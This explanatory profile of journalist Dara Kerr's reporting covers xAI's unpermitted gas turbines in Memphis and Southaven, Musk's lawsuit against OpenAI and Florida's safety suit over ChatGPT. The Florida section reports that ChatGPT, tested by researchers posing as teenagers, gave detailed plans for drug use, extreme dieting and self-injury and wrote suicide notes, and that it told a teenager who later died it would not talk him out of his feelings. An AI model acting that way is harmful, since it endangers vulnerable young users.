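# Dara Kerr's Guardian US reporting on AI companies, their leaders and their safety claims

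## Who Dara Kerr is and how the reporting on AI companies began

Dara Kerr is a technology reporter for Guardian US, the American arm of the British newspaper The Guardian, where she has covered xAI, OpenAI, Meta and Google since December 2024. Much of that work deals with safety claims, meaning public statements by a company or an executive that a product or a site is safe, lawful or adequately controlled. She came from NPR, the American public radio network, and before that worked at the news outlets The Markup and CNET. This account draws on her NPR stories, interviews, other people's descriptions of her work, article indexes and public records, but not on the text of the Guardian articles.

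Kerr is originally from Colorado, spent several years in Latin America and was based in the San Francisco Bay Area when she joined NPR, according to the staff note reprinted in *NPR hires Kerr to cover tech* (Roush, 2023). When she left The Markup, Talking Biz News noted that her freelance work had ranged from El Salvador's civil war to a shepherd in Oakland who uses goats to prevent wildfires. At CNET she covered the gig economy, including sexual assault in ride-hailing, the companies' fights with regulators and how little protection workers had, according to The Markup's staff biography, *Dara Kerr*.

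At The Markup, Kerr built a database of carjackings of Uber and Lyft drivers by passengers, which the companies' safety reports leave out because they cover only deaths and sexual assaults. She drew on police reports, local news, records requests and interviews, as Julia Angwin described in a newsletter for The Markup. In July 2021 Kerr published a count of 124 carjackings over 18 months, 11 of them fatal. A later update brought the total to more than 350 in five years, with 28 deaths. Both counts are minimums, since the database could not include attacks that reached neither the police nor the press. According to a court document that Uber confirmed, passengers allegedly assaulted or threatened its drivers 24,000 times from 2017 through 2020. Uber told Kerr that it took drivers' security seriously and pointed to measures such as an emergency button in its app. She also used court documents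 to investigate Uber's slow responses to police after attacks on drivers, in a story that Longreads recommended.

Kerr started at NPR on 9 January 2023 and covered AI companies from early on. KUOW's *Dara Kerr*, the member station's index of her stories, includes one on OpenAI's reinstatement of Sam Altman as chief executive. The story most directly leading to her Memphis reporting was Kerr (2024), *AI brings soaring emissions for Google and Microsoft*, in which she compared two climate pledges with the companies' own sustainability reports. Google had promised net-zero emissions by 2030. It disclosed deep in an 86-page document that its emissions had risen 48% since 2019 and that it was no longer "maintaining operational carbon neutrality". Microsoft had promised to be carbon negative by 2030 but reported a 29% rise in emissions since 2020. Google declined an interview. NPR disclosed at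 the end of the story that both companies were among its financial supporters.

### The TikTok documents

In October 2024 Kerr worked on a story that had, by accident, far better access to a company's private thinking. Fourteen attorneys general had sued TikTok, alleging that it had designed its app to addict young people and had deceived the public about the risks. Their complaints drew on internal TikTok material that they had agreed to keep confidential, so they blacked it out. Sylvia Goodman of Kentucky Public Radio noticed that she could copy the hidden paragraphs in Kentucky's complaint and paste them as readable text, as her colleague Bobby Allyn explained on NPR (2024). After the station published excerpts, a judge sealed the whole complaint at the state's request. NPR reviewed all the redacted portions and reported on them anyway.

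Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024), in *States probed TikTok for years*, compared that material with TikTok's public statements. TikTok had promoted a tool that prompts teenagers after 60 minutes a day, but in the company's own tests it cut their average daily use only from about 108.5 minutes to about 107. Internally, TikTok judged the tool by whether it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". One executive said that another feature, videos urging people to take a break, was "useful in a good talking point" with policymakers but "not altogether effective".

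Alex Haurek, a TikTok spokesman, responded that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. He also called it highly irresponsible of NPR to publish sealed information. The first objection has some merit, because the reporters were mostly reading summaries by the state's lawyers, who had picked the passages to win a case. But it weakens the quotations more than the test result, since a drop of a minute and a half would probably be small in any context.

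Kentucky's most quotable claim, that an average user is likely to become addicted in under 35 minutes, is less well supported. TikTok had found that a habit forms at 260 videos, and the investigators multiplied that number by eight seconds, which is about as short as the videos get. At 30 seconds each, 260 videos take more than two hours. Allyn (2024) reported that senators soon asked TikTok for the documents themselves.

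### Memphis, September 2024

A month before the TikTok story, Kerr had reported on xAI, which gave her no information. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023 to build an AI that he described as "truth seeking", as quoted in Fortune (2026). It merged with his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 and now also goes by SpaceXAI. Its main product is Grok, a chatbot with fewer rules than its rivals, which people have used to make deepfakes, including sexualised images of women. To supply Grok with computing power, xAI opened the Colossus data centre in south-west Memphis, Tennessee. It occupies a former Electrolux appliance factory of 785,000 square feet, and Musk boasted that the work took 122 days. The site, now often called Colossus 1, runs more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. Grok's training has since moved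 to the larger Colossus 2 nearby.

Kerr told Hendrix (2025), in *xAI's Memphis Neighbors Push for Facts and Fairness*, that the story began with a tip from the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group that litigates. It contacted her because she had been writing about data centres and the climate. She flew to Memphis, looked at the site from outside and spent a few days in the surrounding neighbourhoods. One of them, Boxtown, was founded by formerly enslaved people after the Civil War and lies about a mile from the site. Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, the district's city councilwoman, told Kerr that she had learned of the project from the evening news. Representatives of the local utility had known earlier and had signed nondisclosure agreements.

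NPR and its member stations ran the story in September 2024, and Michigan Public published it in full as *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer*. Kerr reported that at least 18 portable gas turbines beside the factory were burning methane to make electricity. None had an air permit, the official permission to run a source of air pollution. The law center estimated that the turbines could power 50,000 homes, and they had the capacity to emit 130 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. These gases help form smog, and Memphis already had too much of it.

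Both numbers come from *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (Anderson, Garcia and Harrell, 2024), a letter of 26 August 2024 in which the law center and four local groups made their case to the county health department. The lawyers counted the turbines on satellite images. Four were 16-megawatt turbines of a model they could identify from the property line. The other 14 were smaller, at 2.5 megawatts each according to an unaffiliated X user who had studied satellite images. The lawyers took their emissions figures from a manufacturer's guarantee for the small turbines and a West Virginia permit application for a turbine comparable to the large ones.

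The 130 tons is an estimate of what the turbines could emit, and nobody had measured their actual emissions. If the guarantee is per megawatt-hour, the weakest part of the estimate has a limited effect on the total, because the 14 small turbines running all year would account for only about 24 tons and most of the rest would come from the four machines the lawyers could identify.

The missing permits are the firmest finding in the story, because the Shelby County Health Department and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) both confirmed the law center's claim. Neither accepted responsibility. A county spokeswoman wrote that the department regulates gas-burning generators only if they stay in one place for more than 364 days. Since these were mobile, she said, it had no "current permitting authority", and the matter belonged to the EPA. The EPA told NPR that it had issued no permits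 and was "looking into the matter". LaTricea Adams, who runs the environmental group Young, Gifted & Green, compared the situation to "the Spider-Man meme, where everybody's pointing at each other". Kerr later told Hendrix that the EPA said it did not know about the turbines and "kicked me back to the Health Department". The published story does not mention that referral, so it rests on her recollection.

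In the story, Kerr reported the 364-day rule but left out the law center's reason for thinking it did not apply. Federal law exempts some temporary engines. According to Anderson and colleagues, the exemption excludes engines subject to federal standards for new pollution sources, and those standards cover any turbine that burns more than 10 million British thermal units of fuel an hour. Each of the four large turbines was rated at about 155 million. A listener could easily have thought that xAI had found a valid loophole, even though its validity was in dispute.

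Others had reported the story before Kerr. Samuel Hardiman had written about the turbines in the local paper on 10 August, and The Daily Memphian's *Environmentalists urge health department to take action on xAI* (2024) covered the law center's letter the day after the lawyers sent it. NPR added a national audience, the agencies' answers and a good deal of reporting on who had known what.

The turbines were there because the site needed more power than the grid could yet deliver. The utility Memphis Light, Gas and Water expected Colossus to need 150 megawatts of electricity and a million gallons of water a day at full capacity. It had approved 50 megawatts. The other 100 required approval from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, which later granted it, according to a subsequent story in KUOW's *Dara Kerr* index. The daily water demand was about 3% of the capacity of a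 wellfield that also supplies residents' tap water, according to the nonprofit Protect Our Aquifer.

Kerr tried to see the terms of the utility's seven contracts with xAI. When NPR asked for the contracts, a spokesperson said to file a public records request. NPR filed one and was refused on the ground that the requester was not a citizen of Tennessee. Musk and xAI did not answer requests for comment, and in May 2025 Kerr said she had still never received a response from xAI or anyone affiliated with it.

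The project's defenders responded by email and fact sheet. The utility said that residents would notice no effect on their power or water, and that extra electricity sales would bring Memphis $500,000 a year. It expected 300 jobs. Kerr could not establish whether these were permanent, and found that most of xAI's 37 job listings at the time were in California. Mayor Paul Young wrote that xAI had asked for no incentives and would pay its property taxes in full. He saw Musk's choice of Memphis as an endorsement of the city's "get-it-done attitude".

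The utility also said it was discussing a plant with xAI that would cool the computers with treated wastewater. Using wastewater would have addressed much of the concern about drinking water. Scientific American reported that by the summer of 2026, xAI had paused construction of the partly finished plant and the city had never secured a binding agreement.

On 15 September 2024, NPR corrected two errors in the story, neither of which concerned the turbines, permits or emissions. An earlier version had called the Colossus of Rhodes a mythical statue and the Tennessee Valley Authority a state body.

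### The work at Guardian US

Roush (2024) announced Kerr's move in *Guardian hires Kerr as a tech reporter* on 12 December 2024, and Kerr continued to cover the Memphis story at the Guardian. The reference list of a scholarly paper, *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025), credits her with a Guardian article of 9 April 2025 on xAI's "illegal" generators. A library record credits her with *Elon Musk's xAI gets permit for methane gas generators* (Kerr, 2025), dated 3 July. By then the law center had counted 35 turbines, while the mayor had said 15 were in use. Kerr also followed the county's public hearing that April and talked to activists who attended. This part of her Guardian work is the most similar to the NPR trip, with residents, officials and aerial pictures as the main sources.

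Much of her later work on OpenAI and Meta follows court cases. An online index, *Dara Kerr*, lists about thirty Guardian pieces from May to August 2026, and about eight of them concern lawsuits. These include the jury's verdict against Musk and Florida's safety lawsuit in the OpenAI coverage, and a Tennessee trial over harm to teenagers and an employee suit over layoffs in the Meta coverage. A second index, Bridgehead Communications' *Dara Kerr*, lists six titles from January to August 2026, all on teenagers and social media. Court stories draw on complaints, testimony and exhibits, which do not carry equal weight. A complaint gives one side's version, while witnesses testify under oath and can be cross-examined.

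The earnings stories, on Google's quarterly results and SpaceX's first report after its stock market debut, are a different kind of work because the company supplies the figures and the usual comparison is with analysts' expectations. Readers learn little from them about whether a product is safe. Other titles are about technology money in California and Colorado elections.

The longer index needs care because it places Kerr in the United Kingdom and includes a live blog on voter registration and several items that look like newsletters, which other people may have largely written. It is good evidence of her range and of when the pieces ran, but not of who reported a particular fact.

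## The xAI turbines in Memphis and Mississippi: what was said and what was counted

In April 2025, seven months after Kerr's NPR story, the argument over Colossus centered on how many of xAI's gas turbines were running. Paul Young, the mayor of Memphis, said 15, but aerial thermal images from later that month showed at least 33.

### The April 2025 counts

xAI had applied in January for an air permit for 15 turbines, which would let it run them around the clock for the foreseeable future. Turbines had already stood beside the factory for more than six months. They surround the building, so they are hard to count from the ground, as Kerr told Hendrix. The law center therefore arranged a flight with the aviation group Southwings and photographed 35 of them. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline of the dispute, dates those pictures to 9 April.

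Kerr covered the finding for the Guardian. The Daily Climate's *Elon Musk’s AI firm running unpermitted gas generators near Memphis neighborhoods*, a short digest of her story, quotes Amanda Garcia, a senior attorney at the law center, who said xAI had "essentially built a power plant in South Memphis". According to the digest, the group said xAI was using all 35 turbines. An ordinary photograph cannot show that a turbine is in use, only that it is there.

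Mayor Young explained this gap by saying he had talked to xAI and only 15 of the turbines were in use. He said the company was storing the rest on site until a permanent substation was ready. On 24 April the law center flew over again, this time with a thermal camera. By Kerr's account, the pictures showed at least 33 turbines running at once, 18 more than Young had said.

The law center calls the mayor's claim false. Kerr told Hendrix that it "turned out to be probably incorrect information", which fits the evidence better. The images show a single moment some days after Young spoke, and xAI could have switched on more turbines in between. But Young had described the others as stored equipment, and it is hard to see why 18 stored turbines would all be hot on the same day. Young gave the public the number, but xAI may have misinformed him, or he may have misunderstood.

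Even if Young was right, every turbine xAI was running that April lacked a permit, because the company had only applied for them. The difference between 15 and 33 turbines still affected how much pollution the neighbours were breathing and whether they could believe what city hall told them.

The county health department held its public hearing on the permit the day after the thermal flight. Organisers told Kerr that about 500 people came. xAI had stayed away from most earlier meetings but sent a representative to this one. The crowd booed so loudly that Kerr could not make out what he said. Every speaker after him opposed the project. Neil Strebig of The Commercial Appeal, the Memphis daily, reported that the department would need several weeks to review the comments.

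Shortly before the hearing, somebody distributed flyers in the historically Black neighbourhoods near the site, and nowhere else in the city. The glossy flyers promoted xAI and looked like election mail but did not name a sponsor. Kerr said they contained "a lot of actual misinformation", though she gave no examples, and that they seemed to have backfired.

Hendrix asked Kerr how Memphis compared with data centre disputes elsewhere in the country. Kerr said fights over water and electricity were happening all over, but xAI had arrived unusually fast, in secret and without the permits other companies typically obtain first. Musk built his data centre in 122 days, while one of this size normally takes about two years. Kerr found that residents talked little about Musk himself. They wanted an environmental impact statement and somebody to tell them what was going on.

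### The 364-day argument

Whether xAI needed permits depended on whether its trailer-mounted turbines counted as stationary or mobile. The Clean Air Act, the main US air pollution law, requires a permit before anyone builds or operates a major stationary source of pollution. The Shelby County Health Department treated the turbines as mobile under its 364-day rule, but the law center argued that federal standards make turbines of this size stationary however briefly they stay. Under the county's reading, a company could run any number of large turbines for almost a year without a permit limiting their emissions.

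The county never said exactly which exemption it was applying, according to Pallone (2026), a letter to Musk from the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Pallone also suggests that the turbines were about to lose their exemption even under the county's reading. At least 16 were in place by 12 June 2024, so their 364 days ran out on 11 June 2025 unless xAI had moved or replaced them. Six days later the law center, acting for the civil rights organisation NAACP, sent xAI the 60-day notice required before a Clean Air Act suit.

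On 2 July the county approved the permit for 15 turbines. The next day Kerr reported the decision and the NAACP's plan to sue. xAI removed the unpermitted turbines that summer. The law center says its notice came before the removal, but Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, the senior Democrat on the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, stressed in a letter to the EPA that xAI removed them only once it had its permit. Both can be true, since the notice and the permit came just two weeks apart.

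The NAACP never filed the Memphis suit, but the law center appealed the permit and the county's view that temporary turbines don't need one. The local air pollution control board heard the case for seven hours in December 2025, and several members voiced concerns about the department's actions. The board then dismissed the appeals as moot, meaning there was no dispute left to settle, so it never decided whether the county had been right.

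In January 2026, the EPA warned in a new rule on turbines that an exemption for such machines "could leave these engines subject to no emission standards at all". The law center says the rule shows that the supposed loophole does not exist. Scientific American says more cautiously that temporary turbines that exceed federal emissions thresholds may still need permits. The EPA did not enforce the rule against xAI. A spokesperson said that approving turbines was a job for state and local authorities, who had been letting xAI run them.

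### What the city stood to gain

Young and the Greater Memphis Chamber had a serious economic case for Colossus, which helps explain why local officials were slow to press xAI. Ted Townsend, the chamber's president, called it the largest capital investment by a new company in the city's history and began marketing Memphis as the "Digital Delta". Young, the mayor, said his only concern was what the city could get out of the deal. He pointed to a planned $80 million wastewater plant, which would also provide cooling for a nearby power station and a steel mill. xAI would pay the full cost, including the land. Young also expected millions of dollars a year in taxes.

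The promise of tax revenue has held up better than the promise of a water plant. In August 2025 the city council set aside 25% of the property tax from xAI's sites, up to $100 million, for public projects nearby. Companies moving to Memphis often negotiate property tax cuts of as much as 75%, so Young's point that xAI had sought no incentives has some merit. xAI has paused work on the water plant, and the director of Protect Our Aquifer told the council that finishing it would cost another $100 million. The city attorney acknowledged that Memphis was relying on "goodwill and corporate partnership" to get it built. SpaceXAI's president has told the mayor that work could restart in early 2027.

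Amber Sherman, a local organiser whom Hendrix also interviewed, accepted that the city needed the revenue. She objected that the people living nearby had said no, and that this should have ended the discussion.

xAI's own reasons for hurrying are easy to estimate. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, puts the annual revenue of an AI data centre at $10 million to $12 million per megawatt, according to Scientific American. The first 27 turbines at xAI's next site could generate about 495 megawatts. At Cleanview's rate, that much power could support roughly $5 billion to $6 billion a year in revenue. The maximum penalty under the Clean Air Act is $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $1.2 billion a year if a court counted each of the 27 turbines as one. The comparison is crude, since revenue is not profit and some of the power goes to cooling, but it suggests that fines alone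 would not have made waiting for a permit the cheaper choice.

### Southaven

In May 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Musk’s xAI explores another massive methane gas turbine installation* (2025) disclosed that xAI was considering 40 to 90 turbines for its second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2. The company instead put the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where an xAI affiliate called MZX Tech bought a former power plant site on 16 July, the day the law center filed its appeal in Memphis. Brent Mayo, a senior manager at xAI, said that month that the company planned to copy and paste what it had done at Colossus 1.

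Mississippi's environmental regulator took much the same view as Shelby County. It told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines would need no permits because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. Neighbours began complaining about the noise in November.

The law center's counting is easier to check in Southaven than in Memphis, because other people also counted the Southaven turbines. The April 2025 numbers for Memphis are open to the objection that they came from lawyers who were preparing to sue. The total of 35 turbines is fairly safe, because the mayor did not dispute it and said only that 20 of them were idle. The count of 33 in operation is less safe, because it seems to rest on the law center's one thermal flight. Hendrix drove past that month and saw a handful of turbines operating, but that hardly settles the number.

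Evan Simon, a producer at the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight, flew a thermal drone over the site in late January 2026. After several experts examined the images, Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reported 27 turbines, 15 of them running. Public records showed that xAI had used 18 of the 27 since at least November. Floodlight produced the story in partnership with the Guardian, but it was Simon's work, not Kerr's. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the EPA, reviewed the images and called the operation "a violation of the law". The Mississippi regulator told Floodlight that the turbines were still exempt under state law and that the EPA's rule had not changed this.

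After that, the best counts came from the regulator, which found 46 turbines in May 2026, 60 in June and 69 in July. When the NAACP's lawyers asked a court in May to shut the turbines down, they put the number at 33, which was 13 too low. Their undercount does not prove that the Memphis thermal count was right, but it makes exaggeration a less likely explanation for that count.

xAI comes out of the Southaven arithmetic a little better than the headlines suggest. The Next Web's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* passed on a Reuters count from emails between regulators and the company's representatives. In January xAI had said that it was running 27. By Scientific American's account, it added 42 of the 69 turbines during 2026, which leaves 27 at the start of the year, the same number that Floodlight saw. The May total fits as well. WIRED's *Musk's xAI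 Adds 19 New Gas Turbines Despite Ongoing Lawsuit* reported 19 additions between late March and early May, and 27 plus 19 is 46. The company's January total was accurate, at least for how many turbines were on the site. It then more than doubled the fleet without saying so publicly, in the middle of a dispute about that fleet.

By July the plant had a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, comparable to the largest power stations in Mississippi. The first turbines were about to reach the 12-month limit on which their exemption was based. On 30 July, a state commission agreed to let 13 of them run until the end of the year because xAI's permanent plant was late. The agreement lets the newest ones stay until July 2027. The state had approved the permanent plant, with 41 turbines, in March, three weeks after a hearing where nobody spoke in its favour.

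The turbines' effect on the air is much less certain than their number. The NAACP's lawyers estimated that the original 27 could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and by October 2026 their estimate for the site had passed 5,000 tons. Like the 130 tons in the 2024 story, these figures are estimates of potential emissions, not measurements. Taylor Logsdon, who lives nearby, set up three air monitors at her home. A preliminary analysis of four months of readings found fine particles above the EPA's daily health standard about a third of the time, but the readings could not show how much of the pollution came from the plant. In Memphis, a study using NASA data found that nitrogen dioxide rose 3% after xAI arrived. This change is small, and a before-and-after comparison alone cannot rule out other causes.

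Southaven's officials have much the same economic reasons for supporting xAI as Memphis's did. The city's mayor expects more than 100 jobs and about $60 million in extra revenue for the city, the county and the schools. William Jerome, an alderman there, summed up xAI's defence to Scientific American: "So are they unpermitted? Yeah, but they're not illegal."

### The Justice Department and the court

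The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech in federal court in Mississippi on 14 April 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center*, the NAACP argues that the state cannot exempt a source of pollution from a permit that federal law requires. It wants the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, order pollution controls and impose penalties.

In June, days after SpaceX went public, xAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the turbines were mobile, that the NAACP could not sue on its members' behalf, and that only the executive branch may enforce federal law. According to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026), the Supreme Court had declined the year before to hear two cases raising the last argument. If that argument succeeded, it would end private enforcement of the Clean Air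 Act against any polluter.

On 15 June the US Justice Department asked the court to let it join the case in support of xAI and to dismiss the suit. In a filing quoted by the Mississippi Free Press, it wrote that the NAACP "threatens American national, economic, and energy security" by trying to cut off power to AI that supports military operations. The Pentagon's chief AI officer declared under oath that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. By then the Pentagon had a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

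The security argument has some merit because Grok is now trained at Colossus 2, but it justifies less than the department asked for. SpaceX also rents out computing power at both sites to Anthropic, a rival AI company, for $1.25 billion a month, so much of the electricity isn't used for Grok. A wartime need for power might be a reason for a judge to delay a shutdown or order pollution controls first, but it is a weaker reason for refusing to hear whether the plant is legal.

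On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown let the department join the case but not end it, as Lin (2026) reported for Mississippi Today in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*. Brown wrote that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when governments decline to enforce the law. *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a press release from Earthjustice, one of the two groups representing the NAACP, adds that a federal appeals court had refused to pause the proceedings shortly before the ruling. Within days of the ruling, the department filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that the government can end the suit, according to Moltzen (2026) in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*.

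On 30 October, Brown rejected xAI's own motion and answered the question that the Memphis board had avoided. She held that the turbines are not mobile sources under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted, so that exemption does not cover them. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reported that Brown also addressed the company's strongest argument, that it had relied on the regulator's advice. She accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view but found that the court was not bound by it. The advice may still affect penalties, since a company that asked its regulator and got a clear answer looks less culpable than one that never asked.

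The ruling undercuts Jerome's distinction between unpermitted and illegal, but it came on a motion to dismiss, and Brown has not yet found that xAI broke the law. It also doesn't apply to Memphis, where no judge has considered the county's 364-day reading. Earthjustice's case page, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, lists the October ruling as the latest step, and the NAACP's May request for an immediate shutdown appears to be still waiting for a decision.

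## OpenAI and Sam Altman in court: Musk's lawsuit and Florida's safety case

In late April 2026, Elon Musk was in federal court in Oakland, California, accusing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of putting profit before its principles. Musk had helped found OpenAI, which is now a rival of his company xAI. Kerr covered the three-week trial for the Guardian with Nick Robins-Early. In June she covered Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the safety of ChatGPT.

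Musk lost because he sued too late, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Florida's case is at an early stage, and the state has not yet proved its allegations about safety.

### The nonprofit promise

Musk, Altman and nine others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. It promised to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", as quoted in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026). Musk gave it $38 million over several years. By 2017 the founders were convinced they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk wanted control, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018. OpenAI opened the for-profit arm a year later and capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment. It dropped that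 cap in October 2025.

Musk sued in 2024, arguing that his donations to OpenAI had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use money for a stated public purpose. He alleged that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had broken that trust and enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them by investing $13 billion. He wanted up to $150 billion paid into OpenAI's nonprofit, both men removed and the for-profit company dismantled. "It's not OK to steal a charity," he told the jurors, as quoted in AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

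OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk had known about the for-profit plans and supported them. Sarah Eddy, one of the defence lawyers, said his money came with no conditions, so there was no trust to enforce. OpenAI also called the suit an attempt to hurt a competitor, since Musk had by then launched his own for-profit company, xAI.

Pointing to what Musk knew is a good defence against his lawsuit, but it is a weaker answer to the public, who had read the 2015 promise and had no part in the founders' negotiations.

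### Diaries and testimony

Some of the evidence most awkward for OpenAI came from Brockman's diary. In 2017 he asked himself what he really wanted and wrote, "Financially what will take me to $1B?" Florida's lawyers later quoted that line in their complaint, citing a 5 May Guardian story by Robins-Early and Kerr. In another entry, Brockman wrote that the founders "cannot say we are committed to the non-profit". He told the court that his stake in OpenAI is now worth about $30 billion.

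The diary entries show that at least one founder was thinking about personal wealth while OpenAI was presenting itself as free of financial motives. He may not have settled on a plan, since people often write things in a diary that they later reject. He wrote the entries while Musk was himself seeking control of a for-profit OpenAI.

Much of the trial concerned Altman's honesty. OpenAI's board had fired him in November 2023 for not being candid with it, then took him back within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Two of the directors who had removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified about that decision. McCauley described a "toxic culture of lying" and said the board had little confidence that it was getting honest information. Altman testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy business person."

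Toner and McCauley are not neutral witnesses, because they lost their board seats when Altman returned, but a grudge is unlikely to explain all the criticism of him. It had been their job to oversee him, and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had also sent the board memos accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever later said he had accepted Altman's return because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed.

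The trial also reflected badly on Musk. In early 2018 he had proposed taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or folding OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, which fits badly with his complaint about a stolen charity. When asked under cross-examination whether xAI had used OpenAI's models to train Grok, he answered, "Partly". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that Musk had never told him the investments broke any commitment. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This entire trial is a giant irony," when they argued on the last day of testimony about whose statements were accurate.

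Safety came up mainly as part of the argument about motives. Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, told the jury that after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023, OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to safety and "enriched investors and insiders". But Gonzalez Rogers said that existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity, was outside the scope of the trial. According to the headline of Kerr and Robins-Early's story of 30 April, she cut off Musk's "AI doomsday talk". The trial produced much more evidence about whether Altman had been honest with his board than about whether ChatGPT was safe to use.

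### A verdict on timing

On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim. The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have decided otherwise. She immediately accepted the verdict as the court's own finding and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment "as untimely", according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). Local News Matters explained that the claim against Microsoft failed too, because it depended on the breach claim.

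Musk filed his federal suit on 5 August 2024. For the first claim, OpenAI had to show that any harm he was suing over happened before 5 August 2021, according to The American Bazaar. The cut-off dates for the other two claims were somewhat later. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, well before any of these dates. That may be why Molo stressed the 2023 deal, which came after the cut-off dates.

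The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) published, shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a trust, whether anyone had breached it or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unjustly.

Both sides made claims that went beyond what the jury found. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, said the finding confirmed that the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk wrote that the two men had undoubtedly stolen a charity and that "the only question is WHEN they did it!" The verdict does count against Musk's claim that OpenAI had turned to making money behind his back, because the jurors evidently thought he had known enough to sue years earlier.

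Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult. When the deadline passed is a question of fact, and she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. Musk's lawyers were still preparing the appeal on 26 May, and it is unclear whether they have filed it since.

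After the verdict, the court had yet to resolve one part of the lawsuit, whether OpenAI and Microsoft broke antitrust law when raising money (SFist, 2026). That question could lead to a second phase of the trial, but the evidence from the first will not help Musk much. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) quotes the judge's impression that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry".

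### Florida's complaint

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in a state court in Highlands County on 1 June, two weeks after the verdict. Gold's *Florida sues OpenAI, alleging it's unsafe for children* describes the case as the first state lawsuit over the alleged dangers of OpenAI's product. The ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance. Florida wants damages, penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation and a judgment that Altman is personally liable.

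In the complaint, Florida claims direct knowledge only of what OpenAI and Altman said in public. It alleges everything else "upon information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that the state thinks the allegations are true but cannot yet prove them. The footnotes mostly cite news stories, academic studies and other people's lawsuits, and several of the quotations come from the Musk trial. The states that sued TikTok had the company's own research, but Florida appears to have had nothing comparable from inside OpenAI. The complaint is therefore better evidence of what the company promised than of whether it followed through.

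#### "Safe by default"

The fraud count rests largely on an OpenAI statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". Florida argues that the free version has no age check and that the paid one asks for an age without verifying it. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, but they work only if a family chooses to link the child's account to a parent's. The state says that even then, parents receive alerts only in "limited situations" and cannot ask to see what their child has told the chatbot.

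The state also cites a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group whose researchers posed as teenagers. In a typical conversation, ChatGPT gave a brief warning, then detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. It also wrote suicide notes for a fictional 13-year-old girl.

Florida also describes the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. In one message, the chatbot told him it "won't try to talk you out of your feelings". The quotations come from his family's lawsuit. They are probably accurate, because OpenAI could check them against its logs, but the family's lawyers chose which messages to quote.

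OpenAI told Gold that minors "need significant protection" and that it had built this into its products. It cited a tool that predicts a user's age, a more protective version of ChatGPT for minors and people whose age is uncertain, and parental controls. The company added, "We know pointing to this work will not bring a child back."

This reply answers part of the complaint. Raine's death and the researchers' test both came before the parental controls, so they are poor evidence about the product OpenAI was advertising in 2026. The state also does not discuss the age prediction tool, which is very relevant to a claim about what happens by default. But predicting an age is not the same as checking it, and OpenAI gave no figure in its statement for how often the tool is wrong.

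The two sides may argue about the word "helps". Florida treats the slogan as a claim that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, which is stronger than what OpenAI wrote. But under Florida's consumer law, a statement can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer, so OpenAI cannot rely on the literal wording alone. A parent could easily read "safe by default" to mean there was nothing left to set up.

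Some of the complaint's other evidence about teenagers is not specific to ChatGPT. For example, Florida cites a psychiatrist's finding that, in 90% of cases, chatbots supported a depressed teenager's wish to stay in her bedroom for a month. The figure covers several chatbots, and the complaint does not give a separate result for ChatGPT.

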